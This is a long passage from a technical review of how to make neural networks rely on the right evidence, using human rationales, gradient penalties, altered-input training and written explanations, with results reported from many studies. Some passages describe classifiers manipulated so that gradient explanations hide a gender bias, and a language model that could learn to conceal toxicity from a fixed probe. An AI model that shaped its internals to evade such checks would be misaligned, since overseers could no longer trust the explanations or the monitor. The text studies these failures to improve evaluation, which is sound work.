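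Human targets scored better than random and inverted ones on this measure, so they had some effect on the network's gradients, but that effect doesn't explain the rise in accuracy. The measure compares gradients with human marks, so it is closer to a test of agreement with people than a test of what the network relies on.

### When random targets remove the gain

Perhaps HINT and SCR were just poor ways of using good information. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, trained UpDn with four explanation terms at once:

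- When only the marked objects are left in the image, the network should still give the correct answer.
- When only the unmarked objects are left, it should spread its probability evenly over the possible answers.
- Its gradients for unmarked objects should be close to zero.
- Its gradients should line up with the human marks.

Replacing all of an object's numbers with −1 removed it from the image. Training on images with missing objects is a direct form of mechanism-targeted training.

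They used three datasets, each with an ordinary test set and a shifted one that had a different mix of questions. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Test set | Plain UpDn | VisFIS, human marks | VisFIS, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | Ordinary | 71.4 | 72.8 | 69.7 |
| CLEVR-XAI | Shifted | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | Ordinary | 51.8 | 54.8 | 49.8 |
| GQA | Shifted | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
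| VQA-HAT | Ordinary | 37.5 | 38.8 | 37.2 |
| VQA-HAT | Shifted | 28.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

Random marks made the network worse than plain UpDn on every test, so the gain depended on what people had marked. HINT and SCR did not significantly outperform the best baseline on any of these datasets.

The largest gain was on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes and exact marks. Removing random objects during training, which requires no human input, produced about a third of that gain, raising accuracy on the shifted test to 39.1%. The gain from VisFIS on that test shrank to 1.1 points with LXMERT, a stronger network.

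Ying and colleagues tested whether models relied on the marked objects, as well as how accurate they were. On CLEVR-XAI images with only the marked objects left, plain UpDn answered 48.8% of questions correctly and VisFIS answered 76.7%. But a network trained on images with random objects removed reached 73.6%, so most of the improvement probably came from training on incomplete images.

Removing the marked objects is more informative. Without that evidence, plain UpDn still gave its chosen answer an average probability of 55.2%, compared with 43.6% for VisFIS and 60.9% for the network trained with random removals. This is decent evidence that the human marks increased reliance on the right objects, though VisFIS remained far too confident without them.

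A network can also do well on this test by learning to be unsure whenever anything is missing. This apparently happened when Ying and colleagues used only the term that rewards uncertainty. The average probability fell to 4.2%, but the network got just 10.8% of answers right when only the marked objects were left.

The removal tests didn't help predict which networks would do well on the shifted test either. Accuracy on the ordinary test alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted test, and adding the removal scores to the prediction gave a correlation of 0.852.

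Errors in the input may also have held back the earlier methods. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30% of their GQA training questions. If the detector has mistaken a cow for something else, rewarding the network for using that region won't teach it to recognize cows.

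They corrected these errors in the training data and tested on questions whose relevant objects were all present. On the shifted test, UpDn scored 62.5% without an explanation loss. HINT raised this to 64.2%, SCR to 64.3%, supervised attention to 66.2% and VisFIS to 68.8%. All four methods gained less from less precise marks, which often included irrelevant objects nearby. VisFIS, for example, scored 66.4% with these marks. This suggests the content of the marks mattered, although a comparison with random marks would be stronger evidence.

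Reich and Schultz also measured whether answers depended on the relevant objects, and this generally improved along with UpDn's accuracy on GQA. They found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where the annotations are much sparser.

### Supervised attention in language inference

Human rationales have passed a similar control on text. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used the pairs of statements and human explanations that Camburu and colleagues had collected. In this task the second statement is a cue, because a model can often predict the label from its wording alone.

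One study trained three attention heads in BERT's last layer to attend to the words in human explanations. For example, one pair of sentences is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The explanation is that a dog can't be sleeping while it swims, so the heads were trained to attend to "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 89.77% to 90.17%. The gain was larger on a harder subset that a model reading only the second statement gets wrong, where accuracy rose from 79.36% to 80.15%. Accuracy also rose by 0.84 and 0.91 points on two test sets from a different dataset, but it did not improve on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult examples.

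Stacey and colleagues then shuffled the target attention weights among the words of each statement, which left each statement's total weight unchanged. Accuracy fell to 89.50% on the ordinary test and 78.84% on the harder subset, both below BERT with no attention loss. The gain from supervision therefore seems to come from the particular words people chose rather than from more attention to the first statement, which Stacey and colleagues had suggested as a possible explanation.

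This is good evidence that attention supervision can make a model more accurate for the intended reason. It doesn't show how much BERT's reliance changed, because the study measured only accuracy and attention, and a model can use words it barely attends to, as Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers did. The gain on the harder subset suggests that BERT relied less on the second statement alone. Deleting the first statement and counting how many predictions stayed the same would test this directly.

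### Better highlights, similar accuracy

In the study by Strout and colleagues, people preferred the highlights from the network trained on rationales to those from the network with ordinary attention. The rationale-trained network also classified movie reviews more accurately, scoring 90.0% against 88.5%. However, the test set had only 200 reviews, so the difference is three reviews, and the researchers chose each network as the best of several runs. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rationales improved accuracy.

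Their evidence is mainly about agreement with people. To check the judges, they compared the ordinary network's highlights with randomly chosen sentences, and the judges preferred the network's highlights 57% of the time and the random sentences 16%. Training another network on random rationales would have shown whether the better highlights came from the human marks or from having any target at all.

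Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, avoided some of the doubt about whether a model relies on the highlighted text by building that reliance into the model. Their model makes a separate prediction from each sentence of a document, then outputs the one with the highest confidence. That prediction is based only on the selected sentence, so the highlight is faithful at the sentence level, though it may not show which words in the sentence mattered.

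On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim, training this model with human rationales rather than without them raised its match with human-marked sentences from 79.7 to 91.9 on F1, a score out of 100. Accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.7%, which is within the variation between runs, even though the model was now basing its predictions on different sentences.

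Rationales mattered much more for movie reviews, where they raised accuracy from 60.6% to 85.8%. A negative review can contain plenty of praise, and without rationales the model could not identify which sentence reflected the overall verdict. An ordinary BERT that read the whole review scored 90.1%.

Glockner and colleagues found a subtler problem on MultiRC, where the model judges whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true or false. When they removed the human-marked sentences from the documents, an ordinary BERT still recognized 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones. The model seems to have answered "false" whenever it found no support.

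Among false answers that the sentence-selecting model correctly rejected, rationale supervision raised the share for which it selected a human-marked sentence from 36.2% to 80.3%. These selections look much better, but many other unsupportive sentences would probably have led it to reject the same answers. A test that changes the input may therefore show that the model doesn't rely on the marked sentence in particular, even though it is the only sentence the model used.

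Carton and colleagues studied which human rationales are worth learning from. In their basic model, one network selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. When they trained the first network to match human rationales, the model was less accurate than an ordinary BERT on two of three datasets. On MultiRC, for example, it scored 67.0% and BERT scored 68.1%.

They traced part of the problem to treating every error in the selection as equally bad. Showing an ordinary BERT only the human rationales on MultiRC raised its accuracy from 68% to 74%. The gain disappeared once they dropped about 40% of the rationale words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. It therefore makes sense to use a loss that punishes missing words more than extra ones. Some rationales were also harmful. BERT got about a quarter of the examples wrong when it saw only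 the rationale, but would have got 27% of these right from the full text.

After these and other changes, their best models beat BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, though the e-SNLI gain was not statistically significant. They picked each model from dozens of variants, which may have inflated the gains somewhat.

The three best models tagged words as important instead of hiding the rest, so their predictions were no longer guaranteed to come only from the tagged words. The study shows better accuracy and closer agreement with people, but readers can be less sure that the highlights show what the model used.

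### Controls for a claim about reliance

A developer might train a movie-review classifier on human rationales and claim that it no longer uses the director's name. Higher accuracy wouldn't show that the claim is true, and neither would the classifier highlighting the same text as the annotators.

The developer should also train the same network, with the same loss, on random rationales. Shuffling the marks within each review is better than drawing new ones because it preserves the amount of marked text. Inverted rationales are also worth trying, because if they help as much as the human ones, the network can't be benefiting from what people marked. The comparison should include a well-tuned network with no explanation loss, because human rationales could beat random ones simply by doing less harm.

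To test whether the network relies on the director's name, the developer can replace it with another director's name in the test reviews and count how many predictions change. Replacing the name is safer than leaving a blank, especially if training used blanks, because the network may have learned a special response to missing words. If the human rationales worked, the replacement should change fewer predictions than in networks trained on random rationales or on labels alone.

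The developer should report accuracy on the training reviews, on ordinary test reviews and on test reviews where the name no longer predicts the label. A network that has replaced the name with better evidence should improve on the last set and lose little accuracy on the other two. If training accuracy falls sharply and random rationales bring the same improvement, the network has probably only learned to rely less on the name, not to use better evidence. HINT and SCR had a similar effect on VQA-CPv2.

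## Penalizing the model's response to a feature

Mechanism-targeted training penalizes the model during training when its output responds to the director's name. This builds into the loss a test similar to the one a developer runs after training, which is to swap the name and count the changed predictions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalized gradients with respect to features that shouldn't matter, which stopped a network from using a cue that had badly misled it. But a gradient only measures the response to tiny changes, so a network can still respond strongly when the feature changes completely. Later methods try to fix this problem.

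### From a slope to a loss

Let g be a number calculated from the model's output, and let x_d be one feature of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. If the feature changes by a small amount δ, g changes by about δ × ∂g/∂x_d. The gradient ∂g/∂x_d is zero if the model ignores the feature.

Ross and colleagues set A_nd to 1 if feature d should not matter in training example n, and to 0 otherwise. They squared each marked gradient, so that positive and negative values couldn't cancel out, and added this penalty to the task loss:

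penalty = λ₁ × the sum over n and d of (A_nd × ∂g/∂x_nd)²

They also added a small penalty on the size of the network's weights. They set g to the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes, which made training slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone.

Suppose a two-class classifier converts a score z into a probability p of "negative". The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂x_d. For confident predictions, 1 − 2p is close to 1 or −1, so the penalty is close to the squared slope of the score.

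In a linear classifier, the slope is the weight on the feature. If the director's name has a weight of 2 and p is 0.9, the squared gradient is (0.8 × 2)² = 2.56. With a weight of 0.2 and the same p, it is 0.0256. The weight is also the full effect of the name on the score, so a confident linear classifier can't reduce the penalty without relying less on the name. Networks with more layers don't have this property.

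Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients of relevant features instead of shrinking those of irrelevant ones. But they didn't know how large the relevant gradients should be, whereas the right gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the model already gives its answer a very high probability. If a review is scathing from start to finish, slightly softening one complaint shouldn't change the prediction much.

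The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is harder to choose than most settings. Developers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but this favors models that use the cue if the held-out data contain it too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments.

### Two color rules and a gray swatch

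Their first experiment used images of five by five pixels, in which each pixel had one of four colors. Images in one class followed two rules. The four corner pixels were all the same color, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row were all different colors. Images in the other class broke both rules, so a network could classify every image correctly using either rule alone.

Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. Penalizing its gradients at the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, and at intermediate penalty strengths it used a mixture of the two. The switch took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

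Ross and colleagues identified which rule the network used by checking which pixels had the largest gradients. This is weak evidence on its own, because the penalty directly reduces the gradients at the corners. Testing the network on images that followed only one rule would have been better. They did find that a network penalized for using both rules did no better than guessing, but they warn that the penalty was so strong that this result may be misleading.

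The experiment with handwritten digits is more convincing. The network scored 96% on the test images of MNIST, a standard set of images of the digits 0 to 9. Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST by adding a small gray swatch to a random corner of each image. The swatch's shade depended on the digit in the training images, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9, but was random in the test images. On Decoy MNIST, the network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images.

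They then penalized the gradients at the swatch, and accuracy on the Decoy MNIST test images rose to match the network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST. The test swatches were random, so a network that still depended on them would have made more mistakes.

They found the same pattern in a table that combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumors, so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy, but 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. Networks trained with a penalty on the flower measurements scored almost the same with and without them. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) concludes that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions", which seems right for these experiments.

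### Six methods and the same swatch

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradient penalty with five other methods on Decoy MNIST and on a version with pictures of clothing. Three of the five penalize other kinds of attribution: Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network; influence functions, which involve second derivatives; and contextual decomposition, which estimates how much a group of features contributes. The fourth, HINT, described earlier, rewards the network for relying on the right region. The fifth has no explanation loss and adds copies of the training images with the marked area altered.

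They also gave each method arbitrary marks, much as Shrestha and colleagues did for questions about images. To see what the networks' explanations looked like after training, they calculated how strongly gradients and LIME highlighted the swatch. All the numbers are percentages or percentage points, and the last four columns are for digits:

| Training method | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy gain from correct marks | Accuracy gain from arbitrary marks | Swatch in gradients | Swatch in LIME |
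|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9 | 58.3 | – | – | 23.1 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 18.5 | −4.2 | 11.9 | 33.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 20.2 | −22.1 | 2.0 | 37.7 |
| Decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 17.7 | 4.1 | 11.9 | 53.8 |
| Altered images | 98.9 | 87.7 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 36.9 |

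Networks trained on images without swatches scored 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing, so the gradient penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy. On digits, almost all of this gain disappeared when the marks were arbitrary. The decomposition penalty improved accuracy on digits nearly as much with arbitrary marks as with correct ones, so that improvement is weak evidence that the network learned from the marks.

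HINT didn't help at all with clothing. This supports shrinking wrong gradients, since a network rewarded for using the right region can keep using the swatch as well.

The gradient penalty reduced the swatch's gradient score to zero, but LIME still gave it a score of 32.1. Friedrich and colleagues found that methods tended to overfit to the type of explanation they trained on. LIME's score may overstate the swatch's influence, because the network did as well on digits as one trained without swatches. Still, a developer needs to check with a different measure from the one in the loss, because training minimized the gradient score and could have brought it to zero even if the swatch still mattered.

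The methods were less effective on real photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain colored patches that correlate with the diagnosis. None of the methods raised accuracy. The gradient penalty reduced the patches' score in the gradients from 33.2 to 16.6, but explanations of the penalized network then highlighted the dark corners of some images, which the researchers hadn't known were a problem. Penalizing one cue doesn't stop a network from using another that nobody has marked.

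### Language models on unfamiliar text

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried related methods on the language model BigBird. They trained it to match human highlights by raising the importance scores of highlighted words as well as lowering those of other words. The scores came from gradients multiplied by the input, from attention weights, or from an extra model trained to produce them.

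For sentiment analysis, they trained on short movie reviews from a dataset called SST and tested on product, restaurant and full-length movie reviews. For language inference, they trained on e-SNLI, the explanation dataset by Camburu and colleagues, and tested on MNLI, which has more varied sentences. The table shows the results when the loss was the average absolute difference between the scores and the highlights. The first four columns of numbers are accuracies in percent and the last two are F1 scores out of 100:

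| Source of importance scores | SST (trained on) | Products | Restaurants | Full-length movie reviews | e-SNLI (trained on) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradients | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Extra model | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

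None of the methods significantly improved results on the datasets used for training, but several did on datasets the models had not been trained on. Testing only on more SST reviews would have shown no significant benefit from the highlights. The gains on full-length reviews are uncertain, because each figure is an average of only three runs and the results without an explanation loss varied by several points from run to run.

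The experiment doesn't show that gradients are better than attention. Attention did slightly better on sentiment, and gradients did better on inference. Gradients were also more consistent on sentences generated from templates to test particular skills, such as handling negation.

Highlighting each review by hand may not have been necessary either. Joshi and colleagues also marked words automatically using general lists of sentiment words. With gradient scores, this gave 95.8% on full-length movie reviews and 94.1% on restaurants, about the same as human highlights. Words like "awful" are good evidence of sentiment, so this result differs from the success of random targets in visual question answering. But it suggests that the model benefited mostly from learning which words matter in general, rather than from the reasons for particular labels.

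Higher accuracy on new text suggests, but only indirectly, that the model relies less on the quirks of its training data. Joshi and colleagues tested reliance more directly with contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a text that change its correct label. They measured how often the model got the original and all of its edited versions right. On movie reviews, this rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with gradient scores and 81.3% with attention. On an inference test, it rose only from 16.8% to 17.5% and 18.0%, respectively. The improvement on MNLI therefore brought little improvement in how the model responded to edits.

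### A flat gradient with a large effect

A gradient penalty applies only at the training examples, and a network can respond to a feature in between them. Let x be 1 if a review names the director and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a network has learned this score for "negative", where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)):

z = 4s(x) − 2, with s(x) = sigmoid(40(x − 0.5))

When x is 0, s is almost 0 and z is almost −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. When x is 1, z is almost 2 and the probability is 0.88. Adding the director's name therefore reverses the verdict.

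The slope of z is 160 × s(x) × (1 − s(x)). At both x = 0 and x = 1 this is about 0.0000003, so the gradient penalty is close to zero, even after multiplying by 1,000. The slope reaches 40 at x = 0.5, but the penalty never applies there because a review either names a director or doesn't, so x is always 0 or 1. A linear score of z = 4x − 2 would make the same two predictions with a slope of 4, and its squared gradient in the loss would be about 9. Training with the penalty therefore favors the S-shaped score over the linear one, although the name has the same influence on the prediction in both.

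*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows something similar in a small network trained on points in a plane, where only horizontal position was supposed to matter. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the two classes was nearly vertical beside every training point, as intended. But it curved between the points, so vertical position still affected the predictions.

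They could straighten the boundary by heavily penalizing the size of the network's weights, which makes its output change more smoothly everywhere, but this also limits what the network can learn from useful features. They proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a statistical method of fitting smooth functions to data. Unless the fitted function is very smooth overall, it can change with the irrelevant feature even if its gradient with respect to that feature is exactly zero at every training point.

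This may be why the penalty worked so well on Decoy MNIST. The swatch had ten shades, so the network could have kept using it only if its output was flat at all ten values and changed in between. For a word, which is either present or absent, the output would need to be flat at only two values.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses the problem by penalizing the largest gradient found by searching a neighborhood around each training example. For the S-shaped score, the steepest slope within 0.1 of x = 0 is only about 0.00002, but it is 2.8 within 0.4 and 40 within 0.5. The search should therefore cover much of the distance between one real value of the feature and another.

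They tested several versions, including on movie reviews with an artificial cue added. One version searches for the steepest point by repeatedly adjusting the marked features, and another tries random changes. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over groups of test reviews and for the group where each model did worst:

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 50.0 | 0.1 |
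| Gradient penalty at the training examples | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| Largest gradient among random changes | 78.2 | 74.0 |
| Largest gradient found by search | 86.8 | 83.0 |

The model trained on labels alone got almost every review in its worst group wrong, so it was probably following the cue nearly all the time. Penalizing gradients at the training examples helped a lot, and searching the area around those examples helped more. The best method's worst-group result varied by about 12 points between runs, so it isn't yet dependable. Ghitu and colleagues report that their methods scale to BERT, which is far smaller than current language models.

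Researchers have also produced misleading gradients on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues made text classifiers whose gradients pointed to unimportant words while almost all their predictions stayed the same. The gradients of one, an occupation classifier, no longer revealed its strong gender bias. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, were the hardest to mislead. This makes sense, because such a path would cross the steep part of the S-shaped score.

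In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon retrained image classifiers to give very different attributions, and in most cases accuracy fell by only a point or two. When they altered regions of the images to see which ones mattered, one retrained network seemed to depend on much the same regions as before. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020, cited in *Making Fair ML Software using Trustworthy Explanation*, 2020) is about models that conceal unfairness from several explanation methods.

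Those researchers meant to mislead people, whereas a developer using a gradient penalty wants the network to change. But as with attention, the loss depends only on the gradients. If the cue improves accuracy and the network can keep using it while flattening its gradients, ordinary training may produce that result too.

### Training on changed inputs

A more direct approach is to change the feature and penalize the network for changing its answer. In the S-shaped example, the developer would compare the predictions with and without the director's name. The difference is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so the network is penalized even if the slope is flat at both ends. Zaidan and colleagues' contrast copies used a similar idea in reverse, requiring the classifier to become less confident when a good reason was missing.

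Heo, Piratla and colleagues added a second task loss, which trains the network to give the right answer on copies of each example with the irrelevant features changed. They tried averaging this loss over random changes, searching for the change that raises it most, and calculating an upper limit on how much any change within a given range could raise it. The last method gave a nearly vertical boundary in their experiment with points in a plane, without a penalty on the weights, but it becomes impractical for large networks.

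Random changes work poorly when the cue appears in many places. Heo, Piratla and colleagues show this using a linear model with one relevant feature, which predicts the answer with some noise, and D irrelevant features, each of which predicts it exactly. Training with random changes gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D), where K is larger when that feature is less noisy. If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.5 with ten and 0.1 with 90. The weight falls because the model can average the irrelevant features, which cancels out most of the random changes.

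A review could have the same problem if film titles, actors and a familiar style all reveal the director. Changing a few of these at random would leave the others as clues, so the developer would have to change them all together. Heo, Piratla and colleagues got their best results by combining changed inputs with a gradient penalty, particularly when there were many irrelevant features.

Someone also has to decide what to change the feature to. Ross and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer gradients, which don't require rules for making realistic replacements. Incomplete marks are another problem. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, the network trained on altered images gained 20.0 points on digits when the marks covered the whole swatch, but only 6.7 when they covered part of it, because the altered images still contained some of the cue. The gradient penalty gained 19.6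 points from the same incomplete marks and needed far fewer marked examples.

A developer can withhold part of the input from a network instead of training the network to ignore it. Glockner and colleagues' model does this by predicting from one sentence at a time. In Carton and colleagues' basic model, one network selects words and another sees only those words. If the selected words don't include the director's name, the second network can't respond to it directly.

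The name may still have an indirect effect. The network that selects the words reads the whole review, so it could learn to pick out complaints when the review names one director and praise when it names another. The final prediction would then depend on the name even though the highlighted words looked like good reasons. Swapping the name in the full review and rerunning both networks would reveal this, but testing the second network alone would not.

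### Swapping internal states

Interchange intervention training sets a target for what happens inside the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the aim as giving a network an internal causal structure that matches a simpler model of the task. For movie reviews, the simpler model might be one in which the words determine an opinion and the opinion alone determines the label.

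The developer chooses some of the network's internal numbers to represent the opinion. Training then repeatedly takes two reviews, runs the network on both and copies those numbers from the second run into the first. If the first review is negative and the second is positive, the simpler model predicts that the output will change to "positive". If both are negative but name different directors, it predicts that the output will stay the same. The loss penalizes the network when its output differs from these predictions.

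*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains how to use the method to make a network ignore an irrelevant variable. The second input differs from the first only in that variable, and the loss is the task loss plus λ times an intervention loss, as in other forms of rationale supervision. If the swap copies a whole layer that everything later depends on, the network produces the same output as it would for the second input, so the method amounts to changing the input. Copying only part of a layer is more informative, because it tests whether those particular activations encode the opinion.

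According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, an intervention loss of zero guarantees that the simpler model is an accurate abstract description of the network. The formal definition covers every possible pair of inputs, but training can check only a sample. A network could match the simpler model on all the training pairs and still differ from it on others, just as it can have flat gradients at the training examples and steep ones elsewhere.

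*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) also applied the method to language models. These models read text in chunks that may contain several letters, and the paper used swaps to teach them about the individual letters. The tasks included reversing and unscrambling words, where it is easy to say what should happen when one letter changes. Writing down a causal model for judging a movie is much harder, and doing so for the range of tasks people give current language models is harder still.

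### Attention and measured effects

Attention weights are also internal to the network, but a target for them doesn't constrain how the network uses the attended words. In the earlier example, training nearly eliminated the attention penalty on "she", but the word still contributed as much to the weighted average as before. Suppose someone gradually scales up the numbers for "she" while holding the attention weights fixed. The average grows at the same rate whether this is done before or after that training, so a penalty on that rate (the gradient) would not have fallen.

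A gradient also accounts for routes that an attention penalty misses, such as earlier layers or neighboring words, because its calculation includes every step between the input and the output. But it can miss the effect of a large change, such as replacing "she" with "he". Comparing the model's outputs for the two words captures that effect as well as the indirect routes, so it is a stronger target than attention or the gradient. The gains from attention in *ER-TEST* are consistent with this, since a weak target can still push a model in a useful direction, but they don't show that the model has stopped using a cue.

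The same problem can arise with newer targets inside language models. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal numbers. During fine-tuning, the language model is penalized whenever the probe classifies the average of the model's numbers at layer 20 as toxic. The probe stays fixed while the model changes, so the model could in principle learn to represent toxic content in a form the probe doesn't recognize. To find out whether the training worked, a developer would need to measure how toxic the model's writing is, not just what the probe detects.

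Measured effects cover only the changes that someone thought to make. A classifier that makes the same prediction even when a review names a different director might still identify the director from the film's title. Counterfactual simulation training applies such comparisons to reasoning traces, so it also depends on which changes the developer tests.

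## Written explanations as training targets

Because text-targeted training scores only the words of an explanation, a movie-review classifier could learn to write "the plot makes no sense" for every review it labels negative, yet base the label on the director's name. Several researchers have trained language models on scrambled or wrong explanations paired with right answers. These models often answered about as well as models trained on good explanations, though this depended on the task and on what the model had already learned.

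### What a word-by-word loss rewards

To build the e-SNLI dataset, Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 crowd workers explain the labels of about 570,000 pairs of statements. The workers first highlighted the words that decided the label, then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of about 10%.

A network learns to write such sentences one token at a time. It reads the input x and the beginning of the human explanation, then gives a probability to every possible next token. If e_t is the t-th token of the human explanation, the loss is:

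explanation loss = −(the sum over t of log p(e_t | x, e_1, …, e_(t−1)))

For the pair about an adult holding a stick, the human explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Raising the probability of either "not" or "implies" from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59, although "not" reverses the meaning and "implies" is a stock word in these explanations. A network can therefore remove much of the loss by learning how annotators write.

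The loss also doesn't depend on how the network chose its label. In Camburu and colleagues' first design, an encoder turns the two statements into a list of numbers, which goes to both a label classifier and a separate explanation generator. The generator also receives a label as its first word, which is the correct label during training and the classifier's prediction during testing. It learns to produce what a person would say in support of a given label, which may have little to do with why the classifier chose it.

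This network's explanations overlapped in wording with human ones about as closely as human explanations did with each other, with BLEU scores of 22.40 and 22.51. But when the researchers read its explanations for 80 test pairs it had labeled correctly, they judged only 34.68% of the explanations correct.

Another of their experiments suggests that cues are less useful for writing explanations than for predicting labels. A network that read only the second statement of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, but when they trained such a network to write explanations, only about 7 of 100 were correct. Writing a good explanation therefore requires more of the input. However, a network that produces both a label and an explanation can use the whole input for the explanation and still use the cue for the label.

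### Explaining before answering

Camburu and colleagues also tried the opposite order, in which one network wrote an explanation and a second predicted the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell by about two points, to 81.71%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. The order doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the network that reached 64.27% also used attention, and the researchers had selected it for the quality of its explanations rather than its labels. Without attention, the share was 49.8%.

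When a model answers first, its explanation can't affect the label. In this explain-first model, the label has to depend on the explanation because the second network sees nothing else. But a cue can still determine what the first network writes, just as it can when one network selects words for another to read. Human explanations usually reveal the label, and a network that read only those explanations predicted it with 96.83% accuracy.

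For example, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions in this dataset. The first network could use the word as a cue to write "one cannot swim and sleep simultaneously", and the second could recognize a contradiction from that phrasing.

Hiding the input from the second network also lowers accuracy when the explanation leaves out information the network needs. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, gave a network human explanations for commonsense questions. It chose the right answer 84.84% of the time from the explanation and answer choices alone, and 90.42% when it also saw the question. On a later version of the dataset, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%. Current reasoning models write their reasoning before they answer but can still see the question when answering, so the order alone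 doesn't show that they use what they wrote.

### Early tests of the link between explanation and label

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for contradictions among the explain-first model's explanations. They made contradictory versions of each explanation, for example by deleting "not". Another network then proposed new second statements that might make the model write one of those versions.

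In one case, the first statement was about a man snowboarding in midair. Given the second statement "A guy is outside in the snow", the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and correctly labeled the second statement as implied by the first. Given "The guy is outside", it wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and labeled the pair a contradiction.

The search produced about 443 distinct, realistic pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test examples, a success rate of 4.5%. It counted only exact matches with the prepared sentences, so it probably missed others, although the researchers found none when they looked by hand. They point out that contradictory explanations can both be faithful if the model reasoned differently each time. In the snowboarding case, the second network chose its label using only the false sentence, so the explanation did lead to the wrong label. The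 test found bad reasoning but couldn't show whether the explanation was unfaithful.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested models that write a label and then an explanation, using T5, a 220-million-parameter language model. They added random noise to the numbers representing the input. On commonsense questions, the labels and explanations both withstood low noise and degraded at about the same higher noise level. They also found the input words with the largest gradients for the label, masked them and retrained the model. Masking these words damaged the explanations more than masking random words did, and masking the words that mattered for the explanation also damaged the labels.

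They describe these results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is especially weak, since enough noise would ruin even two unrelated outputs. At the noise level where both outputs failed, one explanation had become "a hamburger is a hamburger". The masking test is better evidence that the label and explanation depend on the same words. The two outputs could still use those words differently, with the label following a cue and the explanation following an argument.

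In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether an explanation helps an observer, in their case another T5 model, predict the model's output. But an explanation can help simply by giving away the answer, and they estimate that human explanations in e-SNLI do this about 97% of the time.

For each example, they scored whether the observer was right with the input and explanation (1 or 0), minus whether it was right with the input alone. They averaged this separately over the explanations that gave away the output and those that didn't, then took the mean of the two averages:

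LAS = ½ × (average gain when the explanation leaks + average gain when it doesn't)

Suppose 90% of explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 14 points, while the other 10% lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 11.6 points, but the LAS score is only 2.

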